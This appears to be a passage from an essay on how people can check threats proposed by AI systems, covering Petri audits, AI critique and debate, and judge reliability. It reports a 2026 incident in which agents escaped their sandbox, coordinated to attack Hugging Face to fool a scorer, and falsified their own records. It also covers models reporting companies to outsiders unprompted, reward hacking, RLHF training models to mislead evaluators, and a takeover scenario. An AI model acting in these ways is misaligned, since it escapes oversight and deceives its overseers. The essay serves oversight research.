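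2. An AI system called the *auditor* acts out the situation. It plays the users, invents files and software tools, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach.
3. The *target*, the model under test, responds.
4. Another AI system, the *judge*, quotes important passages from the transcript, summarises it, and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 measures, such as deceiving the user.
5. People sort the transcripts by score and read the ones that look most interesting.

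In one seed, a hospital asks the target to review a complicated case. The patient's files include a memo saying that managers will shut down any AI system that favours expensive treatments. The target also has access to a settings file that could disable this monitoring. The researcher wants to know whether the target disables the monitoring before recommending an effective but expensive treatment.

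In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts per target and five judgments per transcript. In the audits, some models deceived people, undermined oversight and helped with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

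People still had to think of the threats, because Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, but good at turning one seed into many variations. Petri therefore resembled Microsoft's study of redesigned toxins, where a person suspected the danger and AI generated the examples. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios.

### What a transcript proves

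A transcript can show that a behavior occurs at least once, for example that this model disables the monitoring in this situation. The reader doesn't have to trust the judge's summary, because she can look up the passages it quotes. (Anthropic reports that the judge also makes up fewer details when it has to quote first.) If she has access to the model, she can rerun the seed and count how often the behavior recurs.

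She should also read what came before the quoted passage. In tests of whether models would report wrongdoing, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities ought to know. A target that then writes to a regulator may only be following the auditor's suggestion.

A clean result proves much less, because each target went through each seed only five times. A model that misbehaves in 45% of runs of a seed still has a 5% chance of doing nothing wrong in five runs. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of appearing anywhere in 555 transcripts, but it would happen about 100 times in a million such conversations with the public.

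### Reporting a company for dumping clean water

Even when a transcript proves what a model did, people may disagree about whether it was wrong. Anthropic's researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models reported the company to outsiders. Anthropic accepts that this could in principle prevent serious harm, but considers it generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation and misunderstand what they see. Someone more concerned about the victims of a polluting company might prefer a model that reports the company.

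Models also sometimes tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the files explicitly said the water was safe. The files also contained messages about keeping the matter quiet. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing a role in a story in which someone is supposed to expose a scandal. A reader can confirm that the model sent the report but can't tell from that transcript whether it would do so in a real company.

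AI judges don't settle such disputes. Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree about what counts as "misaligned behavior", the broadest of the 36 measures. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, which may be a bias toward models in its own family.

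Anthropic therefore advises users to compare the judge's scores with their own reading of a representative sample of transcripts. The sample has to include some low-scoring transcripts, because someone who reads only what the judge flags will find its false alarms but not the cases it missed.

### Models that notice the test

Invented situations often contain clues that they are invented. Some of Petri's messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later material could recognise as impossible. The auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in a large collection of real chats, and asked almost six times as many questions per message.

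A model that notices clues that it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic found signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when it was being tested, and judged that the model's scores on extreme scenarios probably slightly underestimated its misbehaviour. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if it treats the situation as fiction and does something dramatic.

Researchers can remove clues that a model is being audited when they find them, but a more capable model will presumably notice subtler ones. Audits then become less reliable as models become more dangerous, unless auditors improve at least as quickly as the models they audit.

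### From this model to the next

A transcript is also weak evidence about other models. In Anthropic's experiments, hints such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" made Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to report a company, but had no measurable effect on the other models. If a finding doesn't hold across models from the same year, it may not hold for a far more capable one.

A model's behaviour can also change with its instructions and training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems it should leave alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model's tendency to do this can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in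 the break-in, and found that elaborate cheating became more common during training.

Researchers can measure a behaviour in a series of models and extend the trend, but only if earlier models already showed that behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the break-in, compares the incident with *reward hacking*, getting credit for a task in a way its designers didn't intend. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that six months earlier, a typical published case involved a single agent that altered the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together. Someone who had plotted how often agents altered their tests would have had no trend line for agents working together on that scale.

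Petri's basic set-up has a similar gap, because it tests one target at a time. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after hundreds of other agents invite it to join them.

### The drawing of an air conditioner

Yudkowsky distinguishes plans that people wouldn't think of from plans that they wouldn't recognise as effective even after seeing them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. She can see why running cold river water over a surface indoors might work, but she can't see from a drawing of an air conditioner why it would, because she doesn't know the facts that make it work.

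The example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it, which is why the drawing is useless to her. If she could stand in front of a working air conditioner, she would know in a minute that it cools the air. The visitor might also help by explaining it, starting by letting her feel that air heats up when a piston squeezes it.

People may be unable to check a dangerous plan either by running it or by having it explained. Running it might cause the disaster, and the explanation might depend on hundreds of facts that people have never tested, or come from a deceptive AI system. Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check a superhuman system's decisive plans depends on such cases being common.

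A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, argues that people probably couldn't verify a more capable AI system's best strategies. If people today used all of modern science to solve most practical problems, a tenth-century observer arguably couldn't have verified their best solutions. But the article accepts that no AI system could surprise people in this way at noughts and crosses, because people can work out every possible game.

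Plans other than the best one can also work. Just as a burglar who could pick any lock will still use an open window, a very capable AI system might use a plan that people could easily have recognised, because nobody was guarding against it.

Most threats that AI systems have found so far are ones that people could recognise once they saw them. Go players could see that KataGo's ring of stones was in danger, and curl's maintainers knew what a use-after-free was. But by Wentworth's argument, this record would look much the same even if unrecognisable threats were common. Strategies that AI systems have carried out are better evidence, because an attack can succeed even if nobody would have believed in it beforehand.

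### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the clearest such case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some had tasks that they could not complete by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

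METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control.

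AI safety researchers already knew some parts of this, but others surprised even specialists. The table compares what happened with what people had written or expected.

| What the agents did | What people had written or expected |
|---|---|
| Tried to get credit for tasks without doing them properly | OpenAI points to a boat-racing program from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race |
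| Pursued success in a test far beyond what their developer intended | *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI systems with goals of this kind |
| Organised themselves in large numbers | Cotra expected a few separate escapes or several helpers of one agent |
| Risked failing their own tasks to help the group | Cotra lists this among her surprises |
| Attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored | Cotra expected them to be after the answers |
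| Tampered with the records of their own actions | Cotra and her colleagues had not seen sophisticated attempts before |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* compares the episode with *AI 2027* and argues that none of it was conceptually new. But it appeared before METR's findings, when people knew little about how the agents had cooperated and still thought the agents wanted the answers. Cotra's surprise also doesn't prove that nobody had predicted the other parts, since she may not have read or remembered every prediction.

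Older warnings were less specific. In *How prescient was the early AI safety community*, Luke (2026) asked an AI system to compare several early texts with what had happened by the summer of 2026. The system judged that a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* both got the shape of the problem mostly right and the technology mostly wrong. Luke hadn't checked the assessments. Anyone who knows the outcome, human or AI, can also too easily read it into a general warning. A fairer test would give people who hadn't heard of the incident an old text and descriptions of several possible incidents, and ask them which one the text predicts.

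A general warning is still useful if it leads people to prepare. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), researchers had warned of such incidents for years, but others often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist.

A specific warning might have done no better. Before the investigation, Cotra had seen reports that the agents were leaving notes for each other, and assumed they might be a garbled account of something ordinary, even though she studies these risks for a living and the event had already happened. If somebody had shown her the same scenario in June, far down a long list of AI-generated threats, she might well have rejected it. The raters of griefbots probably accepted too many threats, but experts can also reject real ones that don't fit what they have seen before.

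OpenAI already had its own evidence by then. In late May, one of its teams had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. This was partly a failure to pass information on, which a list of threats would not have fixed.

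### Five weeks to correct the motive

The agents' strategy was recognisable, but understanding it took a lot of work. On 21 July, the day after it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI announced that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "all evidence" suggested the models were intent on solving the test. METR's report, published on 26 August, gave a different main motive. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

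They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents stood to gain nothing, so someone trying to infer their motive from their incentives would have been misled.

The two August accounts differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but adds that in many cases agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they were worried about the scorer. Both explanations can be true, since the incident involved 700 agents over several days.

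The investigators had far better evidence than an intelligence analyst gets about a foreign leader. They could read the agents' messages to one another and the step-by-step reasoning each agent produced before it acted. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and substantially rewrote their report after the second and third visits. They had planned a single two-day visit, and would have missed what they discovered on the fifth day, that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records.

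About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, in which the record shows one command although the agent ran another. The ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it found no sign of anything more ambitious. But a transcript is reliable evidence only if the model can't alter it. People who audit more capable models will need to keep records that those models can't access, or they may end up checking falsified ones.

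OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind most of the attack, so METR also couldn't rerun the events and change one condition at a time, the way Anthropic's researchers had in their fictional companies. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

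The investigation was difficult mostly because there was so much to read, not because it depended on facts like those behind the air conditioner. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and some messages were so compressed that the investigators never worked out what they meant. Christiano had argued that if some threats are impossible to confirm, people should also expect to encounter many that take a hundred hours to confirm. This one took three people several weeks with a great deal of help from AI, but one case can't establish a pattern.

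### Threats that the proposer leaves out

All the checks so far apply only to threats the checker has been shown. If an AI system reported only real threats but left out the one that involved itself, the checker would confirm 100% of the list and see nothing suspicious on it.

METR's investigation shows how hard omissions are to notice, even when there is no proof of bad intent. The investigators couldn't read everything, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. One of the investigators' agents missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart. Another described an incident without making clear that the agent involved had disguised a malicious software change as routine maintenance. The first search for deception also missed the falsified records. METR saw no specific evidence that the agents it relied on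 had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

The agents in the attack also never alerted a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought about doing so. In Anthropic's audits, by contrast, models had tried to report companies for dumping clean water. The comparison isn't exact, because the models were different and Anthropic's had been given an easy way to contact people. Still, anyone who used those audits to predict that the agents in the attack would be, if anything, too eager to report wrongdoing would have been badly wrong.

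People can sometimes estimate what is missing from a list if they have a second source. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. To check whether these were enough, the investigators drew random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They usually couldn't find it. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. After a broader search produced about 1,300 transcripts, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them.

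Future threats leave no message board to sample from, but two lists can partly replace it. Suppose two AI systems independently propose threats to the same hospital. One finds 40 real threats, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second system found half of the first one's threats (20 of 40). If it finds about half of all threats, its 50 suggest a total of about 100. The two lists contain 70 different threats, so about 30 are still missing. In general, if the lists contain *m* and *n* threats and share *k*, the estimated total is

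*mn* / *k*.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every threat is about equally easy to find. If both systems deliberately leave out the same 100 threats, the estimate stays at 100 when the true number is 200. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, might well do that.

A checker can also plant known flaws in the hospital's plans and count how many the AI system reports. If it finds 18 out of 20, it is probably good at finding flaws of that kind. But a system that is hiding a real flaw can report every flaw it recognises as planted and still leave out the real one. The problem of models noticing tests matters more here, because the test has to catch a system that is trying to pass it. One proposed remedy is debate, in which another AI system is rewarded for revealing what the first one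 left out.

### Writing out the whole plan

People can check whether their plans for dealing with a future AI system make sense, even when nobody can test the system itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends writing a detailed story in which a proposed policy improves the outcome. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail this test when their supporters try it.

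For example, someone may propose that the United States should beat China in a race to build advanced AI, but not say what it should do after it wins. The writer of a scenario has to decide what happens the next day, while China is perhaps a year behind. The United States could attack Chinese computer systems, offer to share the technology, or do nothing, and each choice leads to a different story.

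The group found a mistake in its own plans this way while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI systems surpass the best human programmers. The group realised that a robust agreement would require ways to check that both sides were complying, and that much of the necessary technology doesn't exist. They added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their actual policy priorities.

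They also ask whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. A treaty in a story may look stable only because the writer forgot that both countries will look for a way out of it. One reader objected that leaders often act from pride or impulse, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be unrealistic in a different way. The authors accept that people don't always act in their own interest, but want a scenario to explain why when someone doesn't.

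A coherent story about how a policy succeeds is only weak evidence that the policy would work. The AI Futures Project calls writing one a minimum standard, like requiring a builder to submit drawings before winning a contract. It warns that writers can grow more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and that they may fix on one future that isn't very likely. Readers are also prone to the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more likely. An AI system could make the standard easier to meet, because it can write a smooth account of almost any policy succeeding. A failed attempt is more informative than a successful one, especially when it comes from the policy's own supporters.

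The same method can turn a vague fear about future AI into questions that people can investigate. Cotra thinks that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without permission. She describes how this might grow into a takeover. The hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. Meanwhile, the company would hand more work to AI systems, and eventually governments and armies would depend on those systems too.

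Someone examining this story would ask why newer models would side with the older ones, and why the company wouldn't stop. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the July attack. Cotra answers the second question by suggesting that future agents may hide better, so the company never gets such a clear warning. Security staff could test part of that now by asking current agents to keep a hidden program running in a copy of the company's network, and measuring how long they take to find it. Even if the staff found every program within an hour, the result would apply only to current agents.

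## Helping people check with AI critics and debate

Security staff can test how well today's agents hide programs, but they have no test to run for many proposed threats. The main suggestion for these harder cases is to have a second AI system help people by looking for flaws in the proposed threat, since a person may find it easier to judge one objection than a whole scenario.

In *critique*, an AI system lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments while a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gives an everyday example in which two models each propose a travel destination and criticise the other's choice.

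### From a tunnel fire to one circuit breaker

In an invented scenario, an AI system reads the plans of a road tunnel and reports that a fire near the east entrance would fill the escape passage with smoke. It describes three steps.

1. Smoke sensors start the main fans at full power, and the fans blow the smoke west, past the doors of the escape passage.
2. The main fans overload the power supply, so an automatic breaker cuts off less important equipment, including a small fan that keeps smoke out of the passage.
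3. Smoke leaks into the passage while people are walking through it.

The checker is a safety officer who knows little about airflow or electricity. All three steps sound believable to her.

She asks a second AI system for a critique. It objects to step 2, because the small fan is on a list of equipment that the breaker must never cut off. She finds the list, and the fan is on it. If she stopped here, she would reject the threat.

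In a debate, the proposer can reply that the list is from 2019 and that electricians replaced the breaker last year. The critic accepts this but argues that the electricians copied the old settings. The two systems now disagree only about whether the new breaker cuts off the small fan. The officer can have the main fans run at full power one night and see whether the small one stops. This takes a few minutes, and she doesn't have to learn anything about airflow.

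If the small fan keeps running, the scenario fails. If it stops, the proposer wins the disputed point, but the officer is still relying on the critic's choice not to dispute steps 1 and 3. That is reasonable if the critic is competent and trying to win, because it would have attacked the weakest step it found.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a person has to check. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten. Someone checking alone would have to examine all 1,000 claims at the bottom. In a debate, the critic picks one claim at each level, and the judge examines only the last one picked.

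In theory, debate can also settle claims that an attack works against every defence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short proofs could settle any question in PSPACE. Real debaters and judges aren't perfect, so researchers have tested how much these methods help.

### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave people a long passage and a short summary of some aspect of it, and asked them for as many criticisms of the summary as they could think of. People who also saw eight criticisms written by an AI model found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, in roughly the same time.

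Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted to mislead readers. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms from people with help and 73% from people without, so the extra criticisms weren't mostly false alarms.

That is a real improvement, but people with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with the passage in front of them. Most of the extra flaws they found were minor. The models also appeared to detect flaws that they didn't describe, and larger models didn't clearly close this gap. A safety officer can do little with a verdict that something is wrong with a scenario if the model doesn't describe the flaw.

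More recent evidence comes from peer review at the AI conference AAAI, which tried adding AI reviews to human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which reviewers said that the AI reviews raised points people would struggle to catch and missed points people would probably have caught. The survey measured only the opinions of people who chose to answer, but it suggests using an AI critic alongside a specialist.

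The specialist should probably form her own opinion before reading the critique. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a paper using the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial was too small to establish much, but the critique may have pulled the four people towards a single opinion.

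### Debate with human judges

Early tests of debate often failed to help people answer questions about a text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and software marked each quotation that matched the text.

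Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. They were right 78% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one of the two answers and was wrong half the time. Researchers call this setup *consultancy*, and it is close to reading a threat scenario from one AI system.

A judge who couldn't follow the whole dispute could still be sure that a marked quotation was in the story. Debates about threats will only sometimes include facts a judge can be this sure of, such as the settings of the tunnel's breaker.

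Two later studies involved judges with existing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate helped both groups, though its advantage over a single adviser was not statistically significant among the sceptics. When a single adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

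*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, including mirror life. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

| Study | Right answers with one AI adviser | Right answers with debate |
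|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% without help, 78% with it | 60% without help, 88% with it |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

Debate did better than a single adviser in all three studies, which is good evidence for the method. But while debate corrected many mistaken people, it didn't make them reliable. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time on Carro and colleagues' questions. Their percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

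The judges' confidence indicated how likely they were to be right. In the larger sample, which also included people who later discussed the debates in groups, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Combining the votes of several judges also helped, raising accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

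Khan and colleagues may have got the best results because their debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. If so, debate should help people check threats they missed because they didn't know some fact, provided they can confirm that fact.

A weaker AI model can't simply replace the human judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but one small open model fell from 72% to 48%, and most of the others didn't change significantly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best at a given gap between the abilities of the overseer and the system it oversees, but every method worked less well as that system grew stronger.

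### Training that rewards being convincing

A proposer that learns from people's approval may learn to fool them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone.

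The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, using automatic scores that imitated human judgments. People then had three minutes to evaluate the answer to each question and ten to evaluate each program. The training barely improved correctness, but people approved of more answers. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

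Those percentages are false acceptance rates. Even if the evaluators had accepted every right answer, the ratio *s*/*f* would have fallen from about 2.4 to 1.5. If 5% of proposals were real, the share of accepted proposals that were real would fall from about 11% to 7%, which is only slightly better than the 5% expected with no check.

The programming result is surprising because the evaluators could run the programs. But they mostly tried a few simple inputs, and the automatic score had rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, the model's programs were harder to read, and they passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. Running something is a good check only if the person chooses a good test, and a proposer can learn to pass the tests people usually choose.

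These models were small by today's standards. The evaluators were also in a hurry and might have done better with more time, but a person with hundreds of threat scenarios to read will be in a hurry too.

Newer models are also very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Each tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question by text chat. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system was over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

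The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. AI systems made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

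The study measured changes of opinion, so it doesn't show how often people would accept a false threat. Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later, though people may have to decide about a threat sooner than that. Limiting how many claims a proposer may make for each scenario would be a sensible precaution, and would also give the checker less to read.

Debate might protect people from persuasion by giving them persuasive arguments for both sides. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Debate can only help in this way if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, at least on average. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems talking to one person at a time were equally persuasive arguing for truth or falsehood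 when the person was unsure, as most people will be about a threat they have never thought of. Falsehood did relatively worse only against people who were already confident of the truth.

### Honest and deceptive advisers at chess

Chess lets researchers study deceptive advice safely, because the result of the game is clear. A group on the forum LessWrong designed an experiment in which a weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets suggestions from advisers who could beat them both. Some of the advisers secretly want the player to lose. If she wins anyway, she has probably told good advice from bad without being able to find the best moves herself.

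*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a human played against a computer while taking advice from one honest adviser, Zane, and two deceptive ones. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private.

One deceptive adviser in these games suggested a king move that everyone else thought terrible. He felt unable to withdraw it, because an honest adviser wouldn't give way to people he knew to be lying. The player hardly trusted him by then anyway. An AI system might lie more skilfully by giving good advice for most of the game and suggesting a bad move only at the one point where it mattered.

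A few games are too few to show how often people detect deception. The set-up also assumes that at least one adviser is honest, and a company can't guarantee that by running two AI systems.

In Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, an adviser who gave false information when ignored gained more influence over people than an honest one. But ignoring all advice is harmful too. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* describes an experiment at chess tournaments in Lebanon in 2023, where players evaluated positions before and after hearing from an adviser. The weaker players lost the most by ignoring good advice, and a person judging threats she couldn't have thought of is in much the same position as those players.

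### Errors that neither side can find

In the tunnel debate, the critic knew which step to attack. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution for them.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor.

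Exactly one of the dishonest debater's 1,000 claims is false. Her opponent knows that her conclusion is wrong, but he can't say which range contains the factor without finding it first. If he guesses, he will pick a true claim 999 times out of 1,000 and appear to lose. She doesn't know where the error is either, so questioning her won't reveal it. In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but most disputed claims have no such test.

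A long argument that a chain of bank failures will bring down an economy could have the same fault. The critic might have good evidence against the conclusion but be unable to say which of several hundred steps is wrong. An argument that a system is safe could also have this fault, which is worse because people may then stop looking for threats.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It changes what the critic has to do.

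1. One AI system, the *prover*, divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. It doesn't have to name a false one.
3. The prover may challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one error that neither side can find. The estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover gains from challenging these estimates only if it can tell which are too high or too low, and it can't do that without knowing where the error is. So hiding an error from both sides is no longer a winning strategy.

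The mathematical guarantee depends on *stability*, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 100 independent steps to be true isn't stable. If the chance that each step is true drops from 100% to 99%, the chance that the conclusion holds drops to about 37%. With three steps, it drops only to 97%. An honest prover therefore needs a short argument or one with several independent lines of support, and some true claims may have neither.

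The tunnel scenario would easily meet this requirement, but a 40-step story about an international crisis probably wouldn't. An honest prover might then be unable to establish the story even if it were true. That limitation seems acceptable for threats, since people already tend to overrate long stories.

The proof also assumes that the final human judgments are reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies a person questioning a single AI system, allows for mistakes in carrying out a check. Its guarantees depend on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are 5% and 10%, a false claim passes one check at most 15% of the time. Two checks with independent mistakes would reduce that limit to about 2%.

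### From test questions to threats

Almost all these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise score the judges. In most of the debates, one of two answers was right, so the judge could expect half of the claims to be true. Real threats may make up much less than half of the threats an AI system proposes.

Suppose a judge is 88% accurate on both real and false threats, matching the overall accuracy of Khan and colleagues' judges after a debate. She accepts 88% of the real threats and 12% of the false ones. If 5% of the proposed threats are real, about 28% of those she accepts will be real. At the 57.6% accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges, less than 7% will be. Debate could therefore clearly succeed in an experiment even if most of the threats a checker accepts in practice are false.

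Debate should help most where the two sides can point to evidence outside the argument. The three false alarms in the Mythos scan of curl concerned behaviour that the manual described, so a critic with the manual might have caught them. In a nuclear crisis, the dispute might narrow to whether a general would obey an order. No document could settle that, but the people in charge would at least know what their decision depended on. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recommends making this narrowing the main purpose, with AI systems working together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points instead of trying to win.

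A critic also has to make different mistakes from the proposer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent mistakes would have produced less than one such case. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

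*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three independent judges.

Using a critic from a different company may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were most correlated between models from the same company, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found them about as correlated between companies as within them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

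In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, the checker accepted 45 real threats and 190 unreal ones. Suppose 150 of the unreal ones rest on a mistake that the critic also makes, and the critic exposes the other 40 without casting doubt on any real threat. The checker now accepts 195 threats, of which 23% are real, up from 19%. A critic that shared none of the proposer's mistakes could have raised that share close to 100%.

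Researchers could use settled cases to measure how much AI critics help people judge threats. They could take old reports of flaws in curl, remove the reproducers, and ask programmers from other projects to judge each report without AI help, with an AI critique, or after an AI debate. Comparing their judgments with the curl team's verdicts would show how many real flaws and how many false ones they accepted. The test would require AI systems that hadn't learned the verdicts in training.
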